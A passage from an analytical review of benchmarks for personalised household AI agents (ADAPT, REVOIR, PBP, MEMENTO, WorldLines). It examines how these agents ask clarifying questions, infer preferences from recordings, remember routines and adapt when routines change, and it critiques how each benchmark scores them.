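The models also mostly ask the wrong questions when told to always ask. Seven of the eight followed that instruction, but only 6 to 10 percent of their questions matched a hidden rule. GPT-5.4 asked about 28 questions per user and uncovered fewer than two of about 14 rules.

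The test is probably too harsh on these questions. A real person has far more than 14 preferences, and a sensible question about one that isn't on the list counts as a miss. The simulated user also reveals only one rule per match, whereas a real person asked what the assistant should always keep in mind when booking travel might mention three things.

The scores are also somewhat noisy, since most come from a single run. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment three times with DeepSeek V4 Flash, its always-ask score averaged 31.6 percent, up from 26.5 percent the first time. The gap between default and oracle never fell below 62 points in the reruns, which covered two models, so the main finding looks reliable for at least those two.

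### The price of a question

Neither benchmark does much to address the complaint that questions are a nuisance. On ADAPT, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues set the penalty for a question at 0.0005, or 0.05 percentage points of satisfaction, because the versions they compared against did not account for one. At that rate, even the version that always asks would lose only about one point for its 22 questions. On CondAmbigQA, a question carries no penalty unless it exceeds 100 words or the reply exceeds 50. Wu and colleagues subtract a penalty in their definition of the problem but not in their scores.

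REVOIR stops after two questions because its own simulations predict almost no gain from a third. The penalty for asking is too low for consideration of the resident to be the reason. The predictions may be too pessimistic, since REVOIR scores 56.0 percent for unseen residents, 9.5 points below the teacher.

REVOIR's results still hold up if questions burden the resident more. The net scores below are for seen residents, with one or five percentage points of satisfaction subtracted for each question. They assume that every version asks as often as before.

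| Version | Free questions | One point each | Five points each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Baseline | 34.7 | 32.4 | 23.2 |
| Reflection-DPO | 44.1 | 34.3 | −4.9 |
| Always asks | 52.1 | 29.9 | −58.9 |
| REVOIR, no examples | 51.5 | 49.5 | 41.5 |
| REVOIR, with examples | 58.8 | 56.7 | 48.3 |

Five points is a little over a quarter of the value of one preference in a typical breakfast. With that penalty per question, the baseline, Reflection-DPO and constant asking all do worse than never asking, while REVOIR stays well ahead. The complaint is therefore a much better argument against asking 22 questions than against asking two good ones.

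This objection applies more strongly to questions asked for later use. Claude Opus 4.7 needed about four questions for each additional later task it got right when it could choose whether to ask, but roughly 20 when it was forced to ask, which few people would put up with.

Wu and colleagues test each rule only once, but a preference about milk comes up every morning. In the earlier example, the robot is 95 percent sure about the milk. Asking carries a penalty of 0.1 and gains 0.05 per breakfast, so it isn't worthwhile for one breakfast but is for three, provided that the robot remembers the answer. REVOIR as tested would not ask, because it counts only today's breakfast. If the resident is there to correct a wrong carton, waiting for the correction is better still, so asking ahead matters most when the resident won't be there.

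Using a single fixed penalty for asking a question is a simplification. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar method with varying penalties in games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives, and its advantage was largest when the penalty was high. *LHAW* (2026) takes a simpler approach and tells Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the prompt how busy the user is. When the prompt described a busy executive, the model passed 56 percent of the checkpoints in its tasks, compared with 64.9 percent when it described a supervisor waiting for questions, but the model gained more from each question it asked.

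*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) treats a person's attention as a limited resource shared by several tasks, so an agent that searches for an answer itself leaves the person free to help with another task. A robot can check for oat milk by opening the fridge, but it may have to ask the daughter whether she wants toast. Asking disturbs her little if she is standing in the kitchen and much more if she is asleep.

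Asking a question can have drawbacks besides the time it takes. Wu and colleagues warn that an agent built to collect preferences could ask intrusive questions or keep the answers for longer than people expect, and they recommend letting users change and delete what it has stored. A penalty based on word count doesn't account for these drawbacks, since an intrusive question, such as one about someone's health, can be very short.

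## Preference-based Planning: inferring a preference from watching

A robot can learn a resident's preferences by watching, without asking. Preference-based Planning (PBP), a benchmark by Xu and colleagues, tests how well models do this. A model gets three recordings of a resident doing chores and a vague instruction for a new chore, and must plan the new chore the way that resident would. Xu and colleagues first posted the benchmark in February 2025 and revised it with newer models for EMNLP 2026, a conference on language processing.

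Preference-based Planning (PBP) concludes that strong models plan well once they have the preference, and that learning it is the hard part. PBP also allows a fairer comparison between stated requirements and habits than most tests do, because the model either receives a preference in words or must infer the same preference from behavior.

### 290 preferences and three recordings

The preferences fall into three levels.

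| Level | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Action details | 75 | A soft-boiled egg, half a cup of wine |
| Placement and handling | 135 | Fruit on the table, toys in a box |
| Order of subtasks | 80 | Wash before cooking, relax last |

The main experiments cover placement and order but leave out action details, such as how full someone likes their glass, because a robot might get those right just by copying what it saw. The results therefore don't show whether a model can learn preferences about these details.

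The recordings are made in a simulator, OmniGibson, and show no real people. Software picks a preference, a home and some objects, and a rule-based planner then carries out the chores using 17 basic actions, such as moving to an object, picking it up or washing it. OmniGibson is the simulator behind BEHAVIOR-1K, Stanford's collection of 1,000 household activities that people want help with.

Each of the 5,000 test items combines three recordings with a new scene and an instruction. The recordings have no labels, and each may show several patterns, such as where the resident keeps fruit and where they keep DVDs, so the model has to identify which pattern is relevant to the new task.

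Some models get the recordings as video from the resident's point of view, with an overhead map. Others get a text log of every action and a description of the scene, so they don't have to recognize what is in the video. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 work from text logs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro works from video.

### Fruit on the bed

In one item, the resident has an odd preference for putting fruit on the bed. In the first recording, the resident puts an orange and an apple on the bed and a DVD on the table. In the second, the resident puts a banana and an orange on the bed but leaves a club sandwich on the countertop. In the third, the resident puts a strawberry on the bed, a pen on the table and a textbook on the bookshelf.

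The sandwich shows that not all food belongs on the bed. Common sense doesn't help here, since few people keep fruit on a bed. The new scene contains a grape, a pencil and a banana. The published example doesn't give the instruction, so we will assume it is to put them away.

Xu and colleagues score a plan by its edit distance (Levenshtein distance) from a reference sequence of actions. This is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the plan into the reference. A perfect match scores 0, and higher scores are worse.

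Suppose the reference has eight steps: move to the grape, pick it up, carry it to the bed and put it down, then do the same with the banana. In the published answers, which come from older models, GPT-4.1 produced exactly these eight steps, so its distance is 0. Llama 3 8B, a small model, moved both fruits correctly but also put the pencil on the bed. Deleting those four extra steps gives a distance of 4. GPT-4V moved only the grape, and adding the four missing steps for the banana also gives 4. The two models get the same score, although Llama applied the preference too widely and GPT-4V left out half the job.

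The choice of reference can also change the ranking. Commenting on this item, Xu and colleagues write that the pencil should ideally go on the table, as the pen did. Including that in the reference would change the distances as follows.

| Model and input | Reference moves only the fruit | Reference also puts the pencil on the table |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, text | 0 | 4 |
| Llama 3 8B, text | 4 | 2 |
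| GPT-4V, video | 4 | 8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT, video | 5 | 6 |

With the longer reference, Llama scores better than GPT-4.1 even though it put a pencil on the bed, because correcting the pencil's destination takes only two replacements. GPT-4.1 put all the fruit in the right place and nothing in the wrong place, but it loses four points for not moving the pencil.

In placement tasks, the scoring ignores the order of interchangeable objects, so a robot can move the banana before the grape without a penalty. In order tasks, it requires the exact reference order.

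### Three versions of the test

In one version, the model plans directly from the recordings. Its prompt contains the recordings, the instruction, the scene and the possible actions, but doesn't mention preferences.

In another method, which Xu and colleagues call Inferring the Unspoken (InTU), the model first reads or watches the recordings and states in words the preference that applies to the new task. It then plans from a separate prompt that contains this preference, the instruction and the scene, but not the recordings.

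The oracle condition uses the same planning prompt but replaces the model's answer with the true preference. Any remaining error comes from the planning or the scoring.

| Condition | GPT-5.5 (text), placement | Gemini 3.1 Pro (video), placement | GPT-5.5 (text), order | Gemini 3.1 Pro (video), order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan directly from the recordings | 6.07 | 8.72 | 21.92 | 24.51 |
| State the preference, then plan | 2.41 | 4.28 | 12.48 | 12.57 |
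| Plan from the true preference | 0.14 | 0.16 | 9.77 | 10.24 |
| Empty plan, for comparison | 15.80 | 15.80 | 35.87 | 35.87 |

The last row gives the average length of the reference, which is also the error a robot would get by doing nothing. When GPT-5.5 plans directly, its placement error is a little over a third of that length, and its order error is about three fifths. LLaVA-NeXT, an open video model, has a placement error of 15.94 when it plans directly, slightly worse than doing nothing.

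Despite these errors, every language model's plans addressed the literal instruction more than 95 percent of the time in a separate check. A test of goal completion alone would therefore have shown almost nothing wrong.

### Placement is mainly a learning problem

The placement results strongly support the conclusion that learning the preference is the bottleneck. GPT-5.5's error falls from 6.07 to 0.14 when it is given the true preference, so almost none of the original error comes from poor planning. Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro all reach 0.16 with it. Errors this small also suggest that cases like the pencil are rare, or that the instruction usually settles them.

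Telling weaker models what the resident wants solves only part of the problem, because they also plan badly. Llama 3 8B's error falls from 14.74 when it plans directly to 8.22 when it is given the true preference. The error of EILEV, a small model for first-person video, falls only from 12.88 to 11.18.

Wrongly named preferences probably don't explain the whole gap between GPT-5.5's placement error when it infers the preference and its error when it is given the true one. It names 92.5 percent of placement preferences correctly. If it planned those cases as well as it does from the true preference, the other 7.5 percent would have to average about 30 edits each to produce the overall error of 2.41, and 30 edits is almost twice the length of a typical reference. The grading of preferences uses keywords and similarity of meaning, so it may accept near misses such as "apple in the fridge" for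 "fruit in the fridge", which would leave the robot without a place for the banana.

### Order is hard even when the model knows it

The conclusion is much weaker for order. After GPT-5.5 outputs the preference it inferred, its error is 12.48. Replacing that answer with the true preference lowers the error only to 9.77, which leaves 78 percent of it. The remaining share is 66 percent for Claude Opus 4.7, 81 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 84 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

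Xu and colleagues acknowledge that ordering errors persist, but still describe learning the preference as the bottleneck. Moving from planning directly to stating the preference removes 9.44 of GPT-5.5's 21.92 points, which fits their description, but the remaining 12.48 points do not. By this measure, following a known routine is itself hard, which agrees with ADAPT, where the oracle robot still failed about a third of the preferences.

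The scoring may exaggerate the difficulty, though. Suppose a resident wants to relax last, after washing a cup and putting away toys, but has no preference about which of those two jobs comes first. If the reference plan starts with the cup and the robot starts with the toys, the robot has still respected the preference. But if each job takes twelve steps and the two share no steps, the robot's plan is 24 edits away from the reference. Swaps like this in two runs out of five would produce almost all of the remaining error.

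The older results also suggest that part of the error comes from the test. Given the true preference, GPT-4.1 had an order error of 10.31, GPT-5.2 had 10.17 and GPT-5.5 had 9.77. Across the same models, the error from planning directly fell from 26.48 to 21.92. If the error with the true preference mostly reflected weak planning, newer models would probably have reduced it by more. Several strong models from different companies had errors between 9 and 10.3, which looks more like a limit set by the references. Checking only whether the subtasks came in the order the resident cares about would show which explanation is right.

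The comparison between stated and inferred preferences is also less certain for order. GPT-5.5 gains 2.71 points when given the true preference, but the reported variation across three runs is about as large. The effect is probably real, because all four strong models gain something, but it is small compared with the error they make with or without the true preference. For placement, GPT-5.5 follows a stated preference almost perfectly and an inferred one less well, which supports the claim that agents keep what people tell them and miss habits. For order, it departs from the reference in both cases.

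### Why it helps to state the preference first

Putting the preference into words before planning reduces GPT-5.5's error by 60 percent for placement and 43 percent for order. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, the resident always washes fruit before cutting it. When Gemini 3.1 Pro plans directly, it often leaves out the brief washing step. It is much more likely to turn on the tap if it first writes down that the resident goes to the sink before using the knife.

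Writing out the preference explains only part of the improvement. Xu and colleagues also tried a version in which the model has to infer the preference without writing it out, and outputs only the plan.

| Model and task | Plan directly | Infer silently, then plan | State the preference, then plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, placement | 8.72 | 4.56 | 4.28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, order | 24.51 | 15.73 | 12.10 |
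| Llama 3 8B, placement | 14.74 | 9.24 | 9.67 |
| Llama 3 8B, order | 31.79 | 28.13 | 25.46 |

For placement, Gemini gets nearly all of the benefit just from being told to consider the resident's preference, and Llama does slightly worse when it has to state the preference. Stating the preference helps more with order, perhaps because a written rule is easier to follow through a long plan. Gemini's result for stating an order preference is 12.10 here and 12.57 in the main results, a difference too small to affect this comparison.

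Another reason for the improvement is that the model chooses the preference from a list instead of composing it. The prompt for naming the preference lists every possible preference, while the prompt for planning directly has no such list. The comparison therefore changes both whether the model names the preference and whether it sees the options. It is unclear whether the silent version had the list.

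*PREDICT* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2024) found that language models often infer preferences that are too broad. Given the fruit recordings, a model might infer that the resident likes a tidy home, which wouldn't help a robot decide what to do with a grape. *PREDICT* tries to prevent this by breaking preferences into smaller parts and refining them repeatedly. PBP mostly avoids the problem by turning the inference into a multiple-choice question, but a robot in a real home wouldn't have a list that always contains the right answer. PBP's accuracy figures are therefore probably higher than a robot would achieve with an open-ended question.

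### How much the recordings contribute

To find out how much the models learn from watching, Xu and colleagues removed the recordings and asked the models to name the preference from the instruction and the scene alone.

| Model and input | Placement, no recordings | Placement, three recordings | Order, no recordings | Order, three recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, text | 82.0% | 92.5% | 18.7% | 78.0% |
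| Claude Opus 4.7, text | 82.5% | 89.9% | 18.0% | 76.9% |
| Llama 3 8B, text | 39.5% | 73.0% | 6.3% | 67.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, video | 31.9% | 63.3% | 14.3% | 52.1% |

GPT-5.5 gets 82 percent of the placement preferences right without having seen the resident do anything, and the recordings add only about 10 points. Most of these preferences must be easy to guess from the list, the scene and common sense, unlike the one about fruit on the bed. A high placement score is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned about a particular person.

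Order is a much better test of learning from behavior. GPT-5.5 goes from 18.7 to 78.0 percent, a gain of 59 points that it could hardly have made without using the recordings. But plans are also hardest to score for order, and a valid one may get a bad score. PBP measures planning most cleanly for placement, though many placement preferences can be guessed.

Xu and colleagues also varied the number of recordings from one to five for GPT-5.5, Llama 3 8B and EILEV. With more recordings, the models generally got better at naming preferences and planning, but each additional recording helped less. EILEV sometimes did worse with five recordings than with three, probably because the extra video contained more irrelevant material than useful evidence. A robot that has watched a resident for months may therefore do better with a few well-chosen examples than with everything it has seen.

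### Moving to an unfamiliar room

A robot that has learned where a resident puts fruit in one kitchen should be able to apply that preference in another. Xu and colleagues compared tests that used the same room and objects as the recordings with tests in which only the preference stayed the same.

Placement preferences carried over well. GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 95.0 to 92.5 percent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 65.9 to 63.3 percent. Accuracy fell more for order preferences, from 86.9 to 78.0 percent for GPT-5.5, from 86.4 to 76.5 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and from 68.2 to 52.1 percent for Gemini. Gemini lost almost a quarter of its accuracy on order, compared with about a tenth for the two models that used text.

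Xu and colleagues argue that this happens because a preference stated in words leaves out the details of a room, while models that learn from video partly tie the preference to the furniture and textures they saw. They also found that the video models tended to succeed on different items in familiar and unfamiliar rooms. If these models had learned the underlying preference, their successes should overlap more.

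This is a reasonable explanation for the difference between video and text, but it doesn't show that stating a preference helps a robot transfer it. The experiment scores only whether the model names the right preference, so every model puts the preference into words, including the ones whose scores drop the most. Testing whether stating a preference helps would require comparing plans made with and without a stated preference, in both familiar and unfamiliar rooms. A text log also has no textures or lighting, which gives GPT-5.5 an advantage before it has inferred anything.

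### Video and staged residents

The results for GPT-5.5 assume perfect perception. The model receives a log that lists every action and names every object correctly, whereas a household robot would have to get this information from cameras. Xu and colleagues therefore present the text results as an approximate upper limit.

The type of input clearly matters. Llama 3 8B correctly identifies 70 percent of preferences from a text log, averaged over placement and order, while Gemini 3.1 Pro identifies 58 percent from video. Gemini is far better than Llama at planning, so its lower score is unlikely to reflect a general lack of ability. However, no model received both kinds of input, which would have directly measured the effect of using video instead of text.

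Xu and colleagues attribute Gemini's difficulty to extracting preferences from what it sees the resident do, but the results without recordings suggest another cause. When neither model has any behavior to interpret, Gemini names 31.9 percent of placement preferences, compared with 82.0 percent for GPT-5.5. Much of the gap may come from how Gemini receives the new scene, or from other differences in the setup.

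Gemini also receives only one frame per second. In a demonstration that Xu and colleagues list step by step, opening the fridge takes 13 frames. If those frames come from the original 30-frame-per-second video, the step lasts less than half a second and could fall between two of the frames Gemini receives. A higher frame rate might then help Gemini detect some of the steps it misses, such as washing the fruit.

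The residents are also unusually consistent because the planner that produces the recordings follows the preference every time. A real resident would sometimes forget the preference, run out of space on the bed or have a guest who moves the fruit, so three recordings of a real person would be weaker evidence of a preference than three from PBP.

PBP also assumes that the resident wants what they habitually do in the recordings. This is true in the simulation because the software chose the preference first. In a real home, a habit may not reflect a preference, as with the glass on the nightstand.

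## MEMENTO and WorldLines: acting on remembered routines

PBP supplies evidence about the resident with each new chore, so it doesn't test memory. MEMENTO, the benchmark in *Embodied Agents Meet Personalization*, tests whether a robot can repeat a task when the resident no longer describes it in full. WorldLines, a benchmark from June 2026, simulates several days in a household and tests whether an agent can answer questions about what happened and use it in plans.

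### The same task with less in the instruction

MEMENTO has two stages. In the first, the resident gives a complete instruction and adds a personal detail. For example, they tell the robot to take the cup and dish from the kitchen table to the living room, and mention that this is their dinner setup. The robot does the task, and the harness stores the instruction and every thought, action and observation from the run. In the second stage, the resident asks only for the dinner setup.

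The house, the objects and the required result stay the same. If the goal g is a list of objects and the places where they belong, the full instruction is enough to work out g, but the short request is enough only in combination with the memory. The effect of relying on memory is

ΔSR = success rate from memory − success rate with full instructions

Both runs involve moving the same objects to the same places, so a harder chore can't explain a drop in performance. Kwon and colleagues also ran the short requests without memory and found that the models struggled, so common sense alone isn't enough. The comparison between the two runs is imperfect because the prompt for the short request includes five stored memories, which can distract the model but also serve as worked examples.

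Each stage has 201 tasks, set in 12 simulated homes. Of these, 89 depend on what an object means to the resident, such as "my favorite cup", which Kwon and colleagues call object semantics. In these tasks, they placed another object of the same type next to the right one, so the robot has to know which one the resident means. The other 112 depend on user patterns, such as a breakfast routine or how the resident likes the room set up for a movie. A further 36 joint-memory tasks combine two requests, such as one for the favorite cup and one for the "light breakfast" setting, which the robot learned about on different occasions.

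A run succeeds only if every object ends up in the right place, and in the right order where order matters. The last column, calculated from the one-memory scores, gives the success rate expected on joint tasks if the two requests succeeded independently, each as often as a single request does.

| Model | Full instruction | One memory | Two memories | Two memories, expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
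| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 85.1% | 63.9% | 72% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0% | 63.7% | 33.3% | 41% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 91.0% | 67.2% | 36.1% | 45% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.0% | 66.7% | 8.3% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.5% | 35.0% | 8.3% | 12% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 53.2% | 27.4% | 5.6% | 8% |

GPT-4o's measured lead is probably inflated. Kwon and colleagues used GPT-4o to check the tasks and dropped 31 of the original 232 because the model failed them five times in a row. They did not do this for any other model.

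With one memory, every model loses little on object tasks, such as those involving favorite cups, and much more on routines. The overall figures allow a rough estimate of the losses on routines. GPT-4o's overall drop of 9.9 points amounts to about 20 tasks. If all of them were routines, its success on routines fell by about 18 points. The same calculation gives drops of about 54 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 43 for Qwen 2.5 72B. These are upper limits, but the true figures must be close to them if the models lost little on object tasks.

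### Why a routine is harder than a label

In one failed run, the resident asks the robot to set up the candle for a cozy evening. The robot finds the candle on a table in the TV room, moves it to the TV table and stops. This would satisfy most people, but it scores zero because this resident's routine is to put the candle on a chair first and then on a table.

To pick up "my favorite cup", the robot needs to remember only one fact, that the cup is blue. To carry out a routine, it has to recall all the steps in order and match each one to the objects and furniture in front of it. An early mistake also affects the steps that follow.

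Kwon and colleagues examined a sample of runs to see what went wrong. With objects, the models sometimes relied on a generic description, didn't notice that the request referred to something personal, or couldn't find the fact in memory. With routines, they filled gaps with common sense, as in the candle run, or recalled only part of the routine. Kwon and colleagues don't report how often each error occurred, so it's unclear which matters most.

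A robot can also succeed through common sense. When a resident asked for the bedroom to look the way they like it, the robot correctly moved a plant container and a statue from the living room to the chest of drawers. In its recorded thoughts, the robot called these objects suitable for decoration and never mentioned the earlier occasion, so it's unclear whether it remembered anything.

The comparison between objects and routines is uneven because a robot has to get more information from memory to carry out a routine. A request to move "my favorite cup" to the living room table names the destination, and a robot that guesses between two cups will be right half the time. A request for the breakfast routine may name neither objects nor places. Kwon and colleagues did check that both types of request involve about the same number of objects to place.

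The routines are also artificial. GPT-4o invented them to fit existing tasks from PARTNR, an earlier set of rearrangement chores, and they can seem arbitrary, such as putting a candle on a chair before putting it on a table. People's routines usually make more sense, so a robot in a home could sometimes guess a step it had forgotten. Because arbitrary steps are hard to guess, MEMENTO is a strict test of memory, and probably a harder one than most homes would provide.

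### Identifying the routine without carrying it out

Kwon and colleagues also tested recall without acting. They gave the models a short request and a set of stored memories, and asked them to identify the personal knowledge needed for the task. With five memories, GPT-4o was right 98.3 percent of the time and Qwen 2.5 72B 94.4 percent. When the models had to do the tasks, GPT-4o succeeded 85.1 percent of the time and Qwen 67.2 percent.

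Some of that gap is ordinary failure, since Qwen completes only 91 percent of the tasks even with full instructions. If it failed to identify the knowledge in 5.6 percent of cases and otherwise did as well as it does with instructions, it would succeed about 86 percent of the time. That leaves 19 points unexplained for Qwen and, by the same reasoning, about 8 for GPT-4o. Most of the loss therefore seems to occur after the model could have named the routine.

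The prompts may explain part of this. The question included a statement that personal knowledge was relevant and an instruction to look for it. The prompt for acting had the memories before the task as examples, with no mention of the resident's wishes. In PBP, simply telling Gemini to consider the resident's preference removed much of its error, and a similar instruction might have helped here.

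A smaller, 30-task experiment shows how much the form of the memory matters. The robot received full records of earlier runs, short summaries of them, or only the original instructions, which state the personal knowledge explicitly.

| Model | Full record | Summary | Instruction only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 83.3% | 50.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 66.7% | 70.0% | 40.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.3% | 43.3% | 30.0% |
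| Qwen 2.5 7B | 43.3% | 36.7% | 23.3% |

The last column shows the most striking result in MEMENTO. GPT-4o succeeds about 95 percent of the time when the resident gives it a full instruction, but only half the time when the same kind of instruction is one of ten memories, although nothing it needs is missing. The sample is only 30 tasks, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. The result is also relevant to the claim that agents follow stated rules and miss habits, because these "habits" were stated too. The difference was whether the model read the sentence as its current instruction or as a record of an old one.

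Kwon and colleagues conclude that the model also learns how to do the task from the record of a run. Having a record seems to matter more than its details. When they shuffled the steps in GPT-4o's memories, its success rate stayed at 80.6 percent. When they deleted every step that put an object down, it rose to 82.6 percent, a difference of about four tasks.

Four undergraduates didn't have this difficulty when they worked through 20 of the tasks in a text version, with the same five memories that the models received. They completed all 20, including tasks that GPT-4o had failed.

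### Retrieval errors and bad records

The harness searches for memories whose wording resembles the request. The right memory is missing 13.9 percent of the time when the search returns three memories and 3.5 percent of the time when it returns five, but the main experiments always add it back. The search is also easy because it covers only the current home, which has about 17 memories on average, whereas a robot that had worked in one house for a year would have thousands.

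All the models did worse as they were given more memories, especially on routines, even though a larger set is more likely to include the right one. Improving the search didn't reliably help either. Having a language model choose the best three memories raised GPT-4o's success from 79.5 to 84.1 percent. For Qwen 2.5 72B, it roughly halved the number of missing memories, but success fell from 70.1 to 67.2 percent. Kwon and colleagues suspect that the improved search brings in memories that sound relevant but aren't. The 2.9-point drop is only about six tasks, though, so it may be noise.

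For weak models, a bigger problem is that their memories contain their own mistakes. Llama 3.1 8B fails almost a third of the tasks with full instructions, and the harness stores those failed runs too. When it was given clean records of successful runs instead, its success rate on tasks requiring one memory rose from 35.0 to 59.2 percent, only 9.3 points below its score with full instructions. Most of its apparent inability to use memory therefore came from the failed runs in its records. GPT-4o did slightly worse with clean records than with its own.

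### Two routines at once

The expected column in the first table suggests that most of the drop in joint-memory scores occurs because a run with two requests fails if either one fails. Kwon and colleagues instead cite the scores as evidence that models fail to coordinate memories. If GPT-4o handled each request as well as it did in single-memory tasks, its success rate would still fall to about 72 percent. It got 63.9 percent, a difference of three runs out of 36. It also completed 86.7 percent of the individual goals in joint tasks, almost the same as the 88.0 percent it completed with one memory. Llama 3.1 70B is the clear exception, with 3 successes where 16 would be expected.

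The evidence is stronger for tasks that require three memories. GPT-4o succeeded on 22 percent of 41 such tasks and completed only 61.2 percent of the individual goals. Multiplying the separate chances of success predicts 62 percent success on the full tasks, so something else must be causing failures. That may be the tasks' greater length rather than memory. For joint tasks, Kwon and colleagues measure the drop from the average of the two separate runs with full instructions. Running the combined task with full instructions would show how much of the drop comes from length alone.

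### A separate profile of the resident

Kwon and colleagues' remedy is a user profile that stores personal knowledge separately from the records of past runs. The profile is a graph with three levels: the resident at the top, named pieces of knowledge such as "my morning routine" in the middle, and the steps, objects and places that make them up at the bottom. Links marked "before" record the order of the steps. After each instruction, a language model extracts any personal knowledge and decides whether to add an entry or replace an existing one. When a new request arrives, the harness finds the matching entries, and a language model turns them into plain sentences for the robot's prompt.

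Kwon and colleagues report substantial gains on both single-memory and joint-memory tasks. The design addresses the main weakness they found, because the robot no longer has to extract the routine from a long record. But the robot reads the profile as sentences, in addition to its five ordinary memories, so the gain may come from stating the routine plainly, as it did in PBP, and not from the graph. A plain list of routines would be a useful comparison.

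The profile sometimes stores the same object or place under two names. It matched reworded routines to the right entry every time, but in 5 of 20 cases it added a duplicate, such as a "mouse mat" alongside the existing "mouse pad".

Other small tests suggest that real requests would be harder than MEMENTO's. GPT-4o's success rate fell from 90.0 to 73.3 percent when the resident referred to a routine indirectly, by mentioning that they were about to have tea and wanted things the way they like them. It fell from 100 to 83.3 percent when the resident wanted a familiar setup on a different piece of furniture.

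### WorldLines: several days in one household

MEMENTO's memories are separate episodes, each with a clear personal fact. *WorldLines* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2026) simulates a continuous history in which residents talk, move things and change appliance settings, sometimes when the robot isn't there. A language model plans household projects that last several days, such as reorganizing a bedroom, and writes the events. A separate program checks that each action is possible and tracks where everything is.

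The benchmark has 21 planning tasks and 310 questions about these histories, and the agent sees only what happened before a cutoff. Zhang and colleagues compare five memory systems. Each system passes up to five records to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which writes the answers. GPT-4o scores the answers and agrees with the majority of human graders 87.5 percent of the time. All scores run from 0 to 1.

| Memory system | Answers | Relevant events retrieved | Plans |
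|---|---|---|---|
| ObsMem | 0.713 | 0.537 | 0.684 |
| A-mem | 0.575 | 0.355 | 0.542 |
| Mem0 | 0.554 | 0.378 | 0.526 |
| GraphMem | 0.457 | 0.243 | 0.481 |
| MemoryOS | 0.312 | 0.085 | 0.337 |

The middle column shows the main difficulty. A-mem finds a relevant part of the history for 84 percent of the questions, but retrieves only about a third of the events needed to answer them. One evening may contain many small changes, so a search for similar wording can return the right evening but the wrong change. MEMENTO mostly removes this problem by guaranteeing the right memory. A robot in a home would face both the retrieval failures in WorldLines and the failures to act on memories that MEMENTO found.

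In one example, Bob's coffee timer is set to 7:00 on weekdays and 8:30 on weekends. One night he is exhausted and sets it to 4:00 by mistake, and the robot corrects it to 7:00. When asked what time Bob had mistakenly set, Mem0's version answers 8:30, which is his weekend routine. Mistaking the 4:00 setting for a routine would be worse for Bob, because the robot would then make his coffee at 4:00 in the morning.

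### Whether better recall produces better plans

The five systems rank in the same order on plans as on answers, and each system's two scores are within about three points of each other. These similar scores are only weak evidence against MEMENTO that an agent that knows a routine will act on it, because the plans and the questions don't test the same facts and no robot carries out the plans. A language model judges the plans on whether they respect the state of the house, contain possible actions, use what the agent should remember and put the steps in a sensible order. A plan can therefore score well even if it lacks a step whose absence would make a MEMENTO run fail. The main results also group questions by the reasoning they require, so routines have no score of their own.

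MEMENTO provides better evidence on this point, because it tests recall and action on matching requests. WorldLines does show that the memory system makes a large difference to plans written from a long history, but 21 tasks are too few to measure that difference precisely. Zhang and colleagues define the plan score as the average of its four parts, yet the published scores are about one point lower than that average, though this doesn't affect the ranking.

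ObsMem, Zhang and colleagues' own system, keeps separate records of events, the current and past states of objects, how sure the robot can be of each state, and commitments such as promised reminders. If Bob says the laptop is on the sofa, ObsMem stores this as a report, which counts for less than seeing the laptop there. Old states stay in the record, so the coffee timer's history would show 8:30, 4:00 and 7:00 as separate entries.

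ObsMem scores 13.8 points higher than A-mem, the next best system, on answers and 14.2 points higher on plans. This lead may come more from the language model that selects the final evidence than from the separate records. In a test on 62 questions, ObsMem's score fell from 0.699 to 0.597 without its records of object states, and to 0.435 without the selector. Giving A-mem the same selector would show how much the separate records add. ObsMem also needs exact labels for every object and information about who saw each event, which the simulator supplies but a real robot would have to work out for itself.

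### Older models

All the models in MEMENTO date from 2024. The version that Kwon and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, adds experiments with the same generation of models. These include the tests with three memories and the test of recall without acting. WorldLines uses a 2026 model to write its answers, but its tasks are too different to count as a rerun of MEMENTO.

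PBP gives some reason to expect newer models to do better, since GPT-5.5 planned placements almost perfectly when it had the preference in words. But GPT-4o did worst in MEMENTO when it had to pick the relevant sentence out of ten or combine three memories, and PBP's oracle condition tests neither.

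## When a resident's routine changes

MEMENTO tests whether a robot can repeat a routine that stays the same. In a real home, routines change, and some later change back. Wang and Srivastava simulate this with a resident who falls ill, recovers and, in a longer run, falls ill again. The robot only has to find objects, so the simulation tests how well it predicts the resident's habits.

### Ten days of illness

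Each simulated household has two or three residents, eight or nine rooms and 76 to 104 objects. The residents follow their normal routines on days 1 to 13. On days 14 to 23 one resident is ill and stays home, which changes where their belongings tend to be. For example, a glass that is usually in the kitchen is now more likely to be on the bedroom nightstand. The normal routine returns on day 24.

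Several times a day, the robot has to find a particular object. It picks a room, and if the object isn't there, it can try two more. In each room it records every object, its exact spot, the time and the names of the residents present. Wang and Srivastava call each record a sighting. Nobody tells the robot that a resident is ill.

Most of the methods they compare use a nightly update. A language model, Qwen3.8-27B, reads the day's sightings and its current notes about the household, then adds to the notes or revises them. It can't reread earlier days' sightings during the update, so the notes are its only record of them. Two methods choose a room using only these notes. One is a "claim store", in which each note has a condition for when it holds, such as a time of day. The other is a "playbook" adapted from ACE, a published method for rewriting and merging notes.

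When the model chooses a room, "history and notes" also gives it up to forty of the object's latest sightings. "History only" gives it the sightings without the notes. The simplest method, "last-seen", uses no language model. It lists every room where the robot has seen the object, most recent sighting first, and the robot searches them in that order. The method updates the list each time the robot looks into a room.

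| Method | Found within three rooms | First room right |
|---|---|---|
| History and notes | 96.6% | 85.6% |
| History only | 95.9% | 85.2% |
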